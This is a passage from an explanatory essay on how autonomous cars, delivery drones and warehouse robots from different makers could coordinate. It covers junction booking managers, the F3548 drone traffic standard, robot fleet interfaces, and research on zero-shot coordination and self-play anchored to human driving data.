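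Suppose car A, heading north, has booked a tile for the interval between 4.0 and 4.4 seconds from now. Car B, heading east, requests the same tile from 4.2 to 4.6 seconds, and the manager rejects the request. B slows slightly and requests 4.5 to 4.9 seconds, which is free, so both cars cross without stopping.

The manager serves requests in the order they arrive. In early tests, when it refused the first car in a lane, cars stuck behind that car could still book the tiles it needed. To prevent this, Dresner and Stone had the manager use each car's stated speed and arrival time to estimate how far away it was. After refusing one car, the manager turns away cars further back in that lane until a car at the front has a booking.

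Only the messages need a common standard. The manager could change how it chooses, or imitate an ordinary traffic light, and the cars would follow the same procedure.

All the results come from simulation. At a junction with three lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 25 metres per second, the average delay rose to about 0.35 seconds in heavier traffic. An earlier version, with one lane in each direction, was compared with traffic lights. At about one vehicle per second, lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds could no longer keep up, while a manager using a grid of only four tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey. Dresner and Stone describe the reduction in delay as roughly a hundredfold. The advantage on a real street would probably be smaller, because the simulated lights kept to fixed cycles and many real ones respond to waiting traffic.

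A finer grid did not always help. With two lanes in each direction, nine tiles worked worse than four, because cars travelling in opposite directions near the middle of the road competed for the same row of tiles even though their paths never crossed.

Human drivers cannot send requests, so Dresner and Stone added traffic lights for them. An automated car may cross on red if it has a booking that avoids every path open to drivers with a green light. When half the drivers were human, automated cars waited slightly less than human drivers, who were no worse off than with ordinary lights. Delays fell substantially only when fewer than 10% of drivers were human and the lights could turn green for one lane at a time. With 5% human drivers, the average delay fell sharply, but the human drivers waited much longer, and in light traffic they waited longer than at ordinary lights.

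### When the manager fails

A lost message causes only delay, because a car without a confirmation stays out of the junction. If the manager fails completely, traffic stops at the edge and somebody has to direct it.

A manager that keeps confirming bookings after something has gone wrong is far more dangerous. Cars in the junction have to ignore sensor readings that suggest an imminent collision, because the manager schedules many near misses on purpose. Dresner and Stone crashed one car in the simulated junction and counted how many vehicles, including that one, had crashed a minute later.

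| Manager's response | 3 lanes each way | 6 lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps confirming bookings** | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| **Stops confirming bookings** | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| **Stops and warns every car** | 1.4 | 1.8 |

These figures are for automated cars only, in cases where the manager detected the crash immediately. For short delays, each second of delay in detection did about as much harm as 20% of the cars missing the warning.

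Dresner and Stone assumed that an ordinary accident involves one vehicle. With 3.2 vehicles in each accident at their junction, it would be safer overall if accidents became about 70% less frequent. They cited a report for the US Federal Highway Administration that attributed over 95% of accidents to driver error, and estimated that collisions at junctions would fall by more than 80%. The estimate assumes that automated drivers remove human errors without adding new ones. The crash between Talos and Skynet is a reason to doubt that assumption.

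### Filing a drone's flight

Drone operators have gone further than road authorities in building such a service, and theirs does not run on a single computer. *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548), published in 2021 by the international standards organisation ASTM, sets out how it works. Each operator plans its flights through a service supplier, and rival suppliers exchange the plans.

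A supplier describes a flight as a series of boxes of air, each with a start and an end time. It then consults a shared directory, which stores the approximate location of each planned flight and the contact details of the supplier responsible for it. The supplier gets the full plans directly from the other suppliers and compares them with its own. Two flights conflict if a box from one touches or overlaps a box from the other in space and the time windows of those two boxes overlap.

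Suppliers that use boxes don't have to model one another's drones. A drone that navigates poorly or drifts in the wind gets a bigger box, and only its own supplier has to know why. Two carmakers using RSS could disagree about whether a gap was safe because each made its own assumptions about braking. With boxes, each supplier makes such assumptions for its own drone and publishes only the resulting box.

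The aviation authority decides which kinds of flight have priority, and lower-priority flights must be planned around higher-priority ones. Between flights of equal priority, the authority may allow overlaps, in which case the suppliers notify both operators. Otherwise the flight planned first keeps its space. F3548 does not prescribe how the later flight's supplier should find a new route, and if no route exists, that flight cannot go ahead as planned.

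Two suppliers could still plan to use the same airspace at the same time. To prevent this, F3548 gives every plan a version number that changes whenever the plan does. Suppose suppliers P and Q both find a corridor empty at noon and plan to use it at 12:10. P's filing reaches the directory first. Q's filing must include the current version numbers of all nearby plans, but it lacks P's, so the directory rejects it. Q must then fetch P's plan and try again.

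If a drone strays outside its boxes, its supplier adds new ones to show where it may go and alerts the suppliers of nearby flights. Other suppliers must then plan around those boxes too. A drone that stays outside for too long is no longer allowed to return to its original plan.

The directory runs as several synchronised copies, so suppliers can switch to another if one fails. If a supplier's own system fails, its customers cannot start new flights. F3548 covers planning, so drones in the air need another way to keep apart at short range, such as onboard collision avoidance.

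ASTM estimates that planning flights this way makes mid-air collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how often drones stray and how many take part. If drones met at random, even a perfect service would need about 99.5% of them to take part to achieve a hundredfold reduction. If 10% stayed outside the system, 19% of encounters would involve at least one of them, and the service could reduce collisions only about fivefold.

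### Dallas and the American rule

The FAA tested F3548 with six suppliers between July 2022 and April 2023. According to the FAA's *UFT Final Report*, the tests covered conflict detection, monitoring of straying drones, and priority flights.

Commercial use followed in the Dallas suburbs, where in 2024 the FAA authorised two competing delivery companies, Alphabet's Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace without ground observers watching the drones. The companies share their flight plans through traffic management services. This is evidence that competitors will exchange plans in daily business. It is weaker evidence about crowded skies, because with so few operators, an operator can probably route around a conflict or wait briefly.

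CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the current US rule, Part 107, requires most commercial operators to obtain an individual waiver before flying drones beyond visual line of sight. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, that would require operators to plan flights in advance to keep their drones apart. Under a companion rule, the FAA would certify the companies that provide the coordinating service.

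The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the agency sent the rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before a statutory deadline, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

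DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, attributes the delay to a dispute over whether a drone or a crewed aircraft should give way at low altitude. The proposal would reverse the traditional right of way in some cases. Filing plans does not resolve this, because most crewed aircraft do not use the drone service. F3548 can take account of a crewed flight only if someone with the authority marks off the airspace it will use.

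### Robots from several makers in one corridor

Delivery robots in warehouses and hospitals can get stuck like vehicles on a narrow street, when two enter a corridor from opposite ends, have no room to pass, and each waits for the other to back out. If they belong to fleets from different makers, each fleet's software may be able to move only its own robot. Builders can use three main specifications to connect such robots, and each covers a different part of the problem.

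| | What it connects | What it carries | What decides who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VDA 5050** | Robots and one fleet control system | Orders and status reports | The fleet control system |
| **MassRobotics standard** | Robots and any software that receives their reports | Position, speed, destination and planned path | Nothing in the standard |
| **Open-RMF** | The control systems of different fleets | Schedules and proposed changes | A negotiation between the fleets |

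VDA, the German car industry's association, publishes VDA 5050 with the mechanical engineering association VDMA. Under version 3.0, *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), the control system sends each robot its route as a series of points and the segments between them. The control system can release the route in stages, and a robot may drive only as far as the last released point.

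To prevent a deadlock, the control system releases the corridor to robot A and holds robot B outside. When A reports that it has left, the system releases the corridor to B. If A loses its wireless connection, it keeps its order and drives on to the last released point. The control system should therefore release the whole corridor at once, because if it released only half, a lost connection would leave A stopped in the middle.

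VDA 5050 makes the control system responsible for detecting and resolving deadlocks but does not specify how. It standardises the orders, so a buyer can connect robots from several makers to one system and rely on that system's own traffic logic. VDA (2026) announced in April that version 3.0 takes account of robots that plan their own paths for the first time.

The MassRobotics standard, from a Boston robotics non-profit, is narrower. Robots use it to report where they are and where they are heading, but it has no commands. In SAE International's terms, it covers status-sharing and intent-sharing. A hospital could use the reports to display every robot on one map, but it would need something else to decide which robot enters the corridor.

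Open-RMF is free software that grew out of work on hospital robots in Singapore. Each fleet keeps its own control system, and software called an adapter reports the fleet's planned movements to a shared schedule. When two plans conflict, the adapters negotiate. Each proposes its preferred plan, and the other responds with one that fits around it. A separate program, the judge, picks one of the resulting combinations.

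Suppose A and B arrive at the corridor together, and A needs 20 seconds to clear it while B needs 30. B waits 20 seconds if A goes first, and A waits 30 seconds if B does. A judge that minimises total waiting chooses the plan in which A goes first, and B's control system holds B outside.

The negotiation works only if at least one fleet can change its plans. Some makers let Open-RMF read their robots' positions but not send the robots instructions. Other fleets can plan around one such fleet, but two in the same corridor can deadlock because neither adjusts to the other. Open-RMF's guidance therefore allows no more than one in any shared space.

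### Two coordinators for one space

A warehouse can have the same problem if two makers each bring their own VDA 5050 control system. Each system can confirm that none of its own robots is in the corridor and release the corridor to one of them, so that two robots enter. VDA 5050 covers the connection between a control system and its robots, but not between two control systems, so it gives them no way to exchange this information.

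Adding a second coordinating service brings back the original problem, now between services rather than builders. Suppose that on the narrow street, A follows one company's service, B follows another's, and each service flips its own coin. Each car then averages −1.25, the same as when the two builders had independent tie-breakers.

F3548 avoids this by having all suppliers in a region use one directory. Keeping synchronised copies of the directory reduces the risk that a single breakdown will stop everything, but the copies must agree. If a network fault separates them, any copy that cannot confirm it is up to date must stop accepting flights, or two suppliers could book the same airspace. Dresner and Stone instead limited the damage from a breakdown by giving each junction its own manager, because they considered one computer for a whole city "a very sensitive point of failure".

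Separate coordinators that control different spaces can also cause a deadlock, even when neither makes a mistake. For example, one program might control a hospital lift and another the corridor outside it. Robot A is in the corridor and has to enter the lift. Robot B is in the lift and has to leave through the corridor. Each program has given its space to the robot already in it, so neither robot can move. A single coordinator could prevent this by granting the lift and the corridor together.

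### Who gets the slot

A first-come rule favours whoever can ask early. A pharmacy that schedules its drone deliveries a day ahead will get priority over a restaurant that learns of an order ten minutes before the flight, even if the restaurant's delivery is more urgent. Arrival order on a street is harder to exploit, because a car has to be there to claim its turn.

The rule also rewards operators for booking more time than they need. Suppose a corridor has room for one drone at a time and a crossing takes two minutes. If operators book two minutes per flight, 30 flights fit into an hour. If they book six minutes per flight in case they leave late, only ten fit, and the corridor is empty for 40 minutes of that hour.

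F3548 does not require suppliers to share the airspace fairly, but it has them log data that could inform such a requirement later. In a post about the standard, Wing (2020) described negotiation between suppliers as a later addition that would help with fairness. ASTM's project to update the standard, *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, now lists negotiation and fairness among its main topics, along with letting urgent flights displace others. Displacement would help an ambulance drone but make every other operator's booking less dependable.

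Researchers have also proposed selling places in the queue. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) discusses a version of Dresner and Stone's junction in which Vasirani and Ossowski replaced the first-come rule with an auction, which favors drivers who value their time more. A price discourages builders from making cars that exaggerate their need, since the builders would have to pay. But what people will pay depends on their income as well as their hurry, so a rich driver who is slightly late could go ahead of a poor one who is about to lose a job.

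### Why streets have lagged behind

The benefits of a shared coordinating service depend on nearly everyone taking part, so the authority to require participation matters more than any difference in the software. The owner of a warehouse can require every robot to connect to one control system before it enters the floor, and an aviation authority can require anyone who flies to use a traffic service. A city can't require pedestrians to book a crossing, and it would struggle to ban every car without a radio.

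Warehouses and hospitals have people in them, but their robots can still rely on a coordinator because they move slowly and can usually stop safely when somebody steps in front of them. VDA 5050 is not a safety standard, so the builder has to provide that protection separately.

Drone operators also have more time to resolve conflicts, because they usually know the route before take-off and can delay a flight by a few minutes if a supplier finds one. Two cars may have only seconds to choose after detecting each other, for example when a parked van has blocked the view. A service for streets would need a fast connection wherever such meetings occur, and F3548 does not cover places without a persistent connection.

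Roadside equipment is expensive too. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008), co-written by two of the original designers, acknowledges that this cost would make managed junctions uneconomical in some places and describes a system for automated cars that needs no manager. A city that installed managers would pay for them long before human drivers became rare enough for the managers to produce their largest gains.

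Robotaxi companies could start sooner, because their cars already have mobile data connections and would not need a computer at every junction. In Austin, Waymo, Zoox and Tesla could in principle use one booking service for streets too narrow for two cars to pass. They would have to agree on who runs it and mark the same streets as narrow on their maps. Their cars would still have to watch for human drivers, who would not have bookings.

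## The case for machines that adapt to unfamiliar partners

Fixed rules, messages and bookings help only if the other side uses them too, and human drivers will not follow standards written for machines. Cars also last for years, so most vehicles on the road would lack a new standard long after every manufacturer had adopted it. Supporters of adaptation conclude that a competent car must be able to infer or anticipate an unfamiliar partner's convention and carry out its own role in it.

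An adaptive car can coordinate with a partner that does nothing to accommodate it, and it still has some basis for choosing its actions when a radio link fails or dirt covers a number plate.

Suppose that on the narrow street, car B follows a rule that A's builder does not know, and B goes half the time. If A's software predicts B's choice correctly with probability *r*, and A responds to the prediction, A averages 7.5*r* − 5. This is 2.5 with perfect prediction, the same as with a shared rule, and −1.25 with random guessing, the same as with two independent rules. Always yielding to B would average 1, so A does better by acting on its predictions only if more than 80% of them are correct.

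### Inferring the equilibrium from movement

A car can base its prediction on how the other car moves. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, developed a method for this and tested it on a simulated robot that crosses an open space along with simulated people. The robot and the people each try to reach a goal while steering and accelerating as little as possible, keeping their speed low and staying clear of the others. The robot's software is given each person's destination and formulas for these preferences, but not the equilibrium the people are following.

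The software looks for local equilibria, in which nobody gains by making a small change to their own movement. It starts from a guess about how everyone will move and simulates the result. It then replaces the problem with a simpler one that closely resembles it near those paths, and solves that exactly. The solution becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the paths stop changing. The result depends on the starting guess, so the software can find a varied collection of equilibria by starting from many random guesses.

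Each equilibrium in the collection starts with a weight of 1. Ten times a second, the software measures everyone's position and multiplies each weight by the probability of those positions under that equilibrium. The probability follows a bell curve, so it is lower when the measured positions are farther from the predicted ones. The software also merges duplicate equilibria and updates the equilibria to start from the new positions. The robot then plays its part in the equilibrium with the greatest weight.

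On the narrow street, either A or B goes first. Suppose B starts to slow down, and each measurement is twice as probable if A is to go first as it is if B is. The odds in favour of "A first" are then 4 to 1 after two measurements and 32 to 1 after five, so in half a second A's software gives that order a probability of 97%. Some behaviour, such as Odin's stop at the junction in the 2007 race, provides no evidence about the order. If a stationary car is equally probable under both orders, the weights stay the same no matter how many measurements the software takes.

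With two players, the method found two kinds of equilibrium, one for each order of passing, and whoever passed first had a slightly lower cost. With three players, it found eight kinds. In two, the players curved around the middle at an almost constant speed, either all clockwise or all anticlockwise. These two had the lowest costs for everyone. In the other six, the players passed through the middle one after another, with one kind of equilibrium for each possible order.

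Peters and colleagues ran 100 simulations with three players and compared an adaptive robot with one that picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it. All three players, including the two simulated people, did better when the robot adapted. The method also predicted movements more accurately, especially in the middle of a ten-second forecast, when the players settle who passes first. In 100 simulations with five players, the robot gained even more from adapting, because a random choice is less likely to match what four others are doing.

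The computing time rose steeply with the number of players. For three players, the software tracked 50 equilibria. Finding one from scratch took about 50 milliseconds, but updating it took just under 2, so all 50 updates fitted into the tenth of a second between measurements. For five players, it tracked 150, and each update took 131 milliseconds. A planning step took 19.7 seconds when the software updated all of them, and an average of 3.2 seconds once it had merged or dropped many. In 3.2 seconds, a car travelling at 36 km/h covers 32 metres. These runs used a single processor thread, and parallel computing would shorten them because the updates are independent. But the number of possible passing orders rises from six with three players to 120 with five, so crowded streets would remain difficult.

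The method assumes that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium, through cues too subtle for a robot to pick up, and that only the robot adapts. If the partner is a second robot running the same program, each robot tries to follow a choice the other has not yet made. In the simulations, the people had exactly the preferences the robot's software assumed, and their movements came from the same kind of calculation. Real people might follow an equilibrium that none of the software's starting guesses leads to, and the robot could then never infer it. Peters and colleagues left tests with real people for later work.

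Playing the most likely equilibrium also ignores how bad a wrong guess would be. If A is 55% sure that B will yield, "A first" is the more likely order, but A's average payoff is −2.85 for going and 0.9 for yielding. A car should therefore consider all the weights and how bad a mistake would be, as Peters and colleagues suggest as an improvement.

### Ten levers and a stranger

Two cars that meet at a blind bend may have to act before either can infer anything from the other's movements. Designers can instead train each car so that its first move suits a partner it has never met, which researchers call zero-shot coordination. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked which learning method separate designers should all use if their machines must work together but the designers cannot compare the results beforehand. One of their examples was autonomous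 vehicles from several firms.

A game with ten levers illustrates the problem of coordinating with an unfamiliar partner. Two players each pull one lever without conferring. If both pull the same lever, each receives that lever's payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. The levers have no labels that both players can see, so the players have no shared way to tell the nine apart.

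In self-play, two copies of an agent learn together. They settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1 and match every time. Another designer's copies also settle on one of the nine, but probably a different one. In cross-play, researchers test one agent from each pair together, and the two match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would have got 0.9 every time if both had pulled the lever that pays 0.9, which is a focal point because it is the only one with that payoff.

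Other-play changes self-play so that agents learn to choose the lever worth 0.9. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. Self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ that maximizes the score *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximizes the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a symmetry drawn at random for each training game. If both agents always pull "lever 3", the shuffling usually sends them to different levers, so they average 0.11 even in training. Shuffling never moves the 0.9 lever, so two agents that choose it always pull the same one.

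In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe a similar problem for robots on a collision course, which can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Each pair trained by self-play learns to swerve to one side, chosen by chance, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time. If slowing down takes a little longer but avoids a crash whatever the other robot does, it corresponds to the lever with a reward of 0.9.

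Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must give hints about colour or number to help each other play the cards in order. The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, varying the design of the neural network and the random starting point. They also trained some agents to predict whether a card was playable.

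| Training method | Average score with own training partner | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Self-play with other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Self-play with the extra task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **Self-play with both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents' scores with their own training partners are almost identical, so a designer who tested only those pairings would not notice the problem. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

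Other-play also worked better than self-play with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with each type of agent, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. When games with the same deck were compared, the other-play agent did better in 15 cases, worse in three and equally well in two. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 when paired with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so good results among machines from one laboratory do not guarantee good results with people.

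### Ties that other-play leaves open

Other-play can still produce incompatible agents. Treutlein and colleagues showed this with a game of two levers and two rounds. Two players get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they do not, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. In the first round they can only guess. If they match, they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If not, they guess again.

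Repeating and switching both average 0.5 over the two rounds, and relabelling the levers cannot turn one strategy into the other. They therefore score equally under other-play, and separate training runs may produce either. If an agent that repeats is paired with one that switches, they fail in the second round whenever they succeed in the first, and they average −0.5.

Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaker to the training method. Each designer trains several agents with other-play, scores them with the same ranking function and keeps the one with the highest score. The experiments used a neural network with random but fixed settings as the ranking function, and with up to 32 agents to choose from, separate designers almost always ended up with compatible ones. Treutlein and colleagues proved that this version is the best possible solution to the problem as they had formalised it,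 but they found it unsatisfactory because an arbitrary ranking function that every designer must install is a convention agreed in advance, which zero-shot coordination is supposed to make unnecessary. They proposed that designers should share only general ideas, such as a preference for simple behaviour, which would favour repeating over switching, but they could not say exactly where a general idea ends and an implementation detail begins.

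Other-play also requires the designer to know the symmetries, which are easy to identify for coloured cards and much harder for traffic. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for software to find them. The software first trains several self-play agents, then searches for ways of relabelling their observations and actions that turn one high-scoring policy into another. The agents have to try every action occasionally, so that a relabelling also has to work after a mistake. The symmetries found this way include all the ordinary ones and can also link policies that reach the same score in different ways.

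In Hanabi, agents trained with 11 symmetries found this way averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents that used the 120 possible shuffles of the colours and 4.02 for ordinary self-play agents. The method did less well in OvercookedV2, a simulated kitchen where two cooks fill orders together. It raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the score with an agent's own training partner fell from 162 to 28. A robotaxi company would probably not accept such a loss among its own cars for a small gain with unfamiliar ones. The method also fails in the game with two levers and two rounds, because it still cannot choose between repeating and switching.

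Sometimes no option stands out, and partners have to settle on a choice during the encounter. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, let two agents point at five cards over seven rounds before each privately chose one. They succeeded if they chose the same card, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. Self-play agents always succeeded with their training partners but only at the chance rate with strangers. Other-play agents succeeded at the chance rate with both, because training had removed their arbitrary habits without replacing them.

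Human strangers might solve this by watching each other's gaze. An artificial version gave each agent a map of the parts of the scene that its partner's neural network had just weighted most heavily. Training rewarded agents for focusing on the objects that their partners were about to focus on. Agents from separate training runs then chose the same card 82% of the time. Removing other-play, the shared maps or the training to focus on objects brought cross-play back down to about the chance rate. The full method also had the highest cross-play scores in OvercookedV2 and in a game where two agents have to collect apples together, although it beat other-play only modestly in OvercookedV2, by 132 to 117.

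Benintendi and colleagues tested only artificial partners, and their training runs differed only in the random starting point. The maps also pass directly from one agent's program to the other's. Rival carmakers would have to agree on how to format and send them, so the method would need much the same cooperation as sharing plans. A car without that link would have to infer the other car's focus from its movements.

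### Partners that do follow arbitrary conventions

Other-play assumes that the stranger's designer has also prepared it for strangers. If the stranger was trained by ordinary self-play, pulling the lever that pays 0.9 is the worst possible choice.

| | Stranger trained by self-play | Stranger trained by other-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull one of the nine levers** | 0.11 | 0 |
| **Pull the lever that pays 0.9** | 0 | 0.9 |

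In this game, the safer-looking lever is still the better bet if more than 11% of strangers pull it, because guessing among the nine levers seldom produces a match. An arbitrary convention is worth much more on the road, because nearly all drivers in a country follow the same one, as if almost everyone pulled lever 3. A car designed to favour neither side of the road, because left and right are symmetrical, would be useless in both France and Britain.

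Other-play would also discard arrival order, a good tie-breaker on the narrow street. Arrival order has no effect on the payoffs, so swapping "first" and "second" is a symmetry of the game. During training, a car that goes when it arrives first would half the time meet partners that go when they arrive second, so it would average −1.25 and learn to ignore arrival order. Treutlein and colleagues use a general version of other-play that also shuffles which player is which. With that version, two cars that had to decide simultaneously could do no better than choose at random, for an average of about 0.42. A rule that favours the uphill car could survive, because restarting on a slope is harder and so the two directions are not interchangeable.

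Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, took the opposite approach and exposed an agent to as many arbitrary conventions as possible so that it would learn to recognise and follow them. They give the example of a car that has learned to drive only among people who keep to one side of the road and struggles where everyone keeps to the other.

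The method starts with a small group of training partners and multiplies their conventions by relabelling. In another example, an agent learns to direct drivers who stop at red and go at green. Swapping the colours creates drivers who stop at green or blue, so the agent has to observe a driver's behaviour to determine which signal to use. The software relabels only what the learning agent observes and does. For that agent, the effect is the same as changing the partner, so the method also works with partners whose programs nobody can alter.

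In Hanabi, adapting to unfamiliar partners raised scores by up to 17%. Those partners came from the same kind of training as the ones the agent had practised with, but scores also improved with other-play agents, which it had not met in training. An agent has to observe its partner before it can adapt. In a two-round lever game, it has to guess in the first round and can copy the partner's first choice in the second.

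### Self-play anchored to human driving

A driverless car can start with some knowledge of the drivers it will meet, because its builder can record how local people drive. The simplest way to use these recordings is to train a program to imitate them, but this takes a lot of data, and small errors can lead the car into situations that the recordings don't cover. Self-play gives a car unlimited practice in simulation, but can lead to habits that people find strange. Several recent projects combine imitation with self-play.

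Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used recordings from Waymo's public dataset to train a small program to estimate how likely a human driver is to take each possible action. They then trained a car in self-play with minimal instructions, giving it 1 point for reaching its destination and subtracting 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A penalty kept the car's behaviour close to the human estimates, which is why researchers call such training "anchored".

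For each situation, the penalty is proportional to the sum of *h* × ln(*h* ÷ *p*) over all possible actions, where *h* is the estimated probability that a human takes the action and *p* is the probability that the car does. If human drivers yield 90% of the time, the sum is 0 for a car that does the same, 0.37 for one that yields half the time, and 1.76 for one that yields 10% of the time.

A little human data can help a lot, perhaps because the car can learn to drive through self-play and needs the recordings only to learn which of several workable ways of driving people use. If two conventions earn the same points in self-play, even a small penalty on one is enough to decide between them.

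The researchers tested the software in 10,000 recorded scenes that they had not used for training. It controlled one car while everyone else followed their recorded paths.

| Training method | Human driving used | Collisions that were the car's fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play alone** | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| **Anchored self-play** | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| **Anchored self-play** | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
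| **Anchored self-play** | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| **Anchored self-play** | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| **Imitation** | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made no clear difference. However, the anchored cars left the road more often than those trained by self-play alone. They also tended to wait for others to pass where the pure self-play cars squeezed through narrow gaps. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, during which the software simulated about 63 years of driving.

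Recorded drivers do not brake or speed up in response to the car, even if it edges forward, so the test measures how well the car fits in with what people did, not how well it negotiates. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their cars among copies of themselves and among simulated cars that brake according to a formula. None of these three settings pairs cars from separate training runs, which would be the closest equivalent to a meeting between two companies' cars.

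In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) anchored self-play to a large model of human traffic instead of a small sample of recordings. On a benchmark of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, their cars scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. The gap between simulated and recorded paths shrank by about two-thirds. They intend the cars mainly as simulated traffic for testing other driving software. If several builders tested against the same simulated traffic, their own cars could drift towards the same habits without anyone having planned a standard.

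Self-play may matter less than these results suggest. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a car that learned among up to ten copies of itself with one that was the only learner in recorded and formula-driven traffic. The self-play version showed no consistent advantage across six simulated tests, even with twice as many training updates.

### Human habits as a common convention

Koopman suggests making automated cars drive as typical people do. If rival builders modeled their cars on drivers in the same city, the cars could share conventions for who goes first as well as common signals. Half an hour of recordings may be enough to do this, and the cars would be compatible with human drivers as well as with each other.

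The builders would need recordings of drivers with the same habits. Cornelisse and colleagues trained and tested their cars on the same dataset, and warn that a small amount of data may have been enough partly because the driving in it is so uniform. Companies with their own fleets collect data wherever they operate. Cars from two companies that had learned in different cities could therefore misunderstand each other when both companies expanded to a third city, much like the copies of GPT-3.5 that had learned American and Indian conventions.

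Cars that imitate people also copy their inconsistency. Suppose that on a hilly version of the narrow street, drivers follow the habit of letting the uphill car go first 90% of the time. If two automated cars each follow it at that rate, independently of each other, both go in 9% of meetings and both wait in another 9%, for an average payoff of 1.15. If the rate is only 70%, the average is −0.65. Cars that always did what most drivers do would average 2.5 in both cases. Human drivers avoid much of this trouble because they watch each other and adjust. For coordination, a builder should therefore copy the most common choice, but a realism benchmark like the one Chang and colleagues used gives higher scores to cars that reproduce the whole range of human behaviour.

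A car can also treat local habits as a first guess and correct it by observation. Peters and colleagues gave every equilibrium the same starting weight, but a car could begin with odds of 9 to 1 that the uphill car will go first. If each measurement then favoured the opposite order by 2 to 1, four measurements would make that order more likely, and six would make the car more than 80% sure of it. At ten measurements a second, the car would correct a wrong first guess in about half a second. This works only if the other driver's movements reveal a plan early enough.

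Human data are scarcest for the encounters that cause robotaxis trouble. Each scene in the Waymo dataset lasts nine seconds, so 30 minutes is about 200 scenes. Few are likely to show two cars face to face with room for only one to pass, and none could show a standoff lasting several minutes. Recorded paths also leave out the wave or nod that people often use to settle such an encounter. No human driver has shown how a car that can travel equally well in either direction, like the Zoox, should signal that it is backing up to make room. Delivery drones have even less human traffic to copy, so their builders cannot count on taking a convention from people.

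## Whether a mismatch clears once the machines see each other move

Two cars that start out on different equilibria may resolve the mismatch themselves, because each can observe the other, replan several times a second and switch to the other order of passing before anything goes wrong. If this removes most mismatches, builders could leave coordination to the software in each car. Otherwise, they need rules, messages or a coordinating service agreed in advance. Two research groups have tested this in simulation and got opposite results.

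### Two simulations that disagree

*ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) presents a program that computes equilibrium paths for several cars at once. The program starts from a guess about each car's path and typically settles on the equilibrium nearest to that guess. In the test, two cars merged, one from a ramp and one from a main road. Each ran its own copy of the program, followed the start of its plan and then planned again. The researchers ran 100 simulations from random starting positions and deliberately gave the two cars very different guesses.

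In about a third of the runs, the cars began with clearly different predictions. In one, the car on the ramp planned to merge behind the other car, which planned to let it in ahead. After 0.2 seconds, both planned for the ramp car to go first. About 94% of the mismatches soon cleared, leaving 2 in 100 runs. In those, each car's plan stayed nearly constant instead of switching back and forth.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest that a mismatch can clear when one of the equilibria becomes physically impossible. Suppose two cars approach a gap at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so each needs 10 metres to stop. If A is just under 10 metres from the gap and B is 20 metres away, B can still stop before the gap but A can't. The only remaining equilibrium is for A to go first, and both programs can infer this without sharing a convention.

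A merge suits this process because the cars keep moving and the ramp ends. On the narrow street, two cars that both yield come to a stop, and either could still go first as long as they stand there.

*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that builds paths for all the robots from one-second movements. A second search discards any combination of paths in which a robot could do better by changing only its own path. The combinations that remain are equilibria, and the program picks the one that minimizes a formula the user supplies. At a crossroads with two robots, robot 1 crossed first when the formula gave it at least half the weight, and robot 2 crossed first otherwise.

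In an appendix, Engle and colleagues describe tests in which the robots followed different equilibria. Without replanning, the robots could not react to each other, and they collided in most of the cases tested. In another version, each robot observed the others' new positions at every step, replanned, and chose the equilibrium that was best for itself. Almost all scenarios still ended in a collision. The rare exceptions had simple geometry, such as cars that started far apart on a racetrack. The paper gives no counts, so "almost all" may refer to only a handful of scenarios.

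| | Le Cleac'h and colleagues | Engle and colleagues, with replanning |
|---|---|---|
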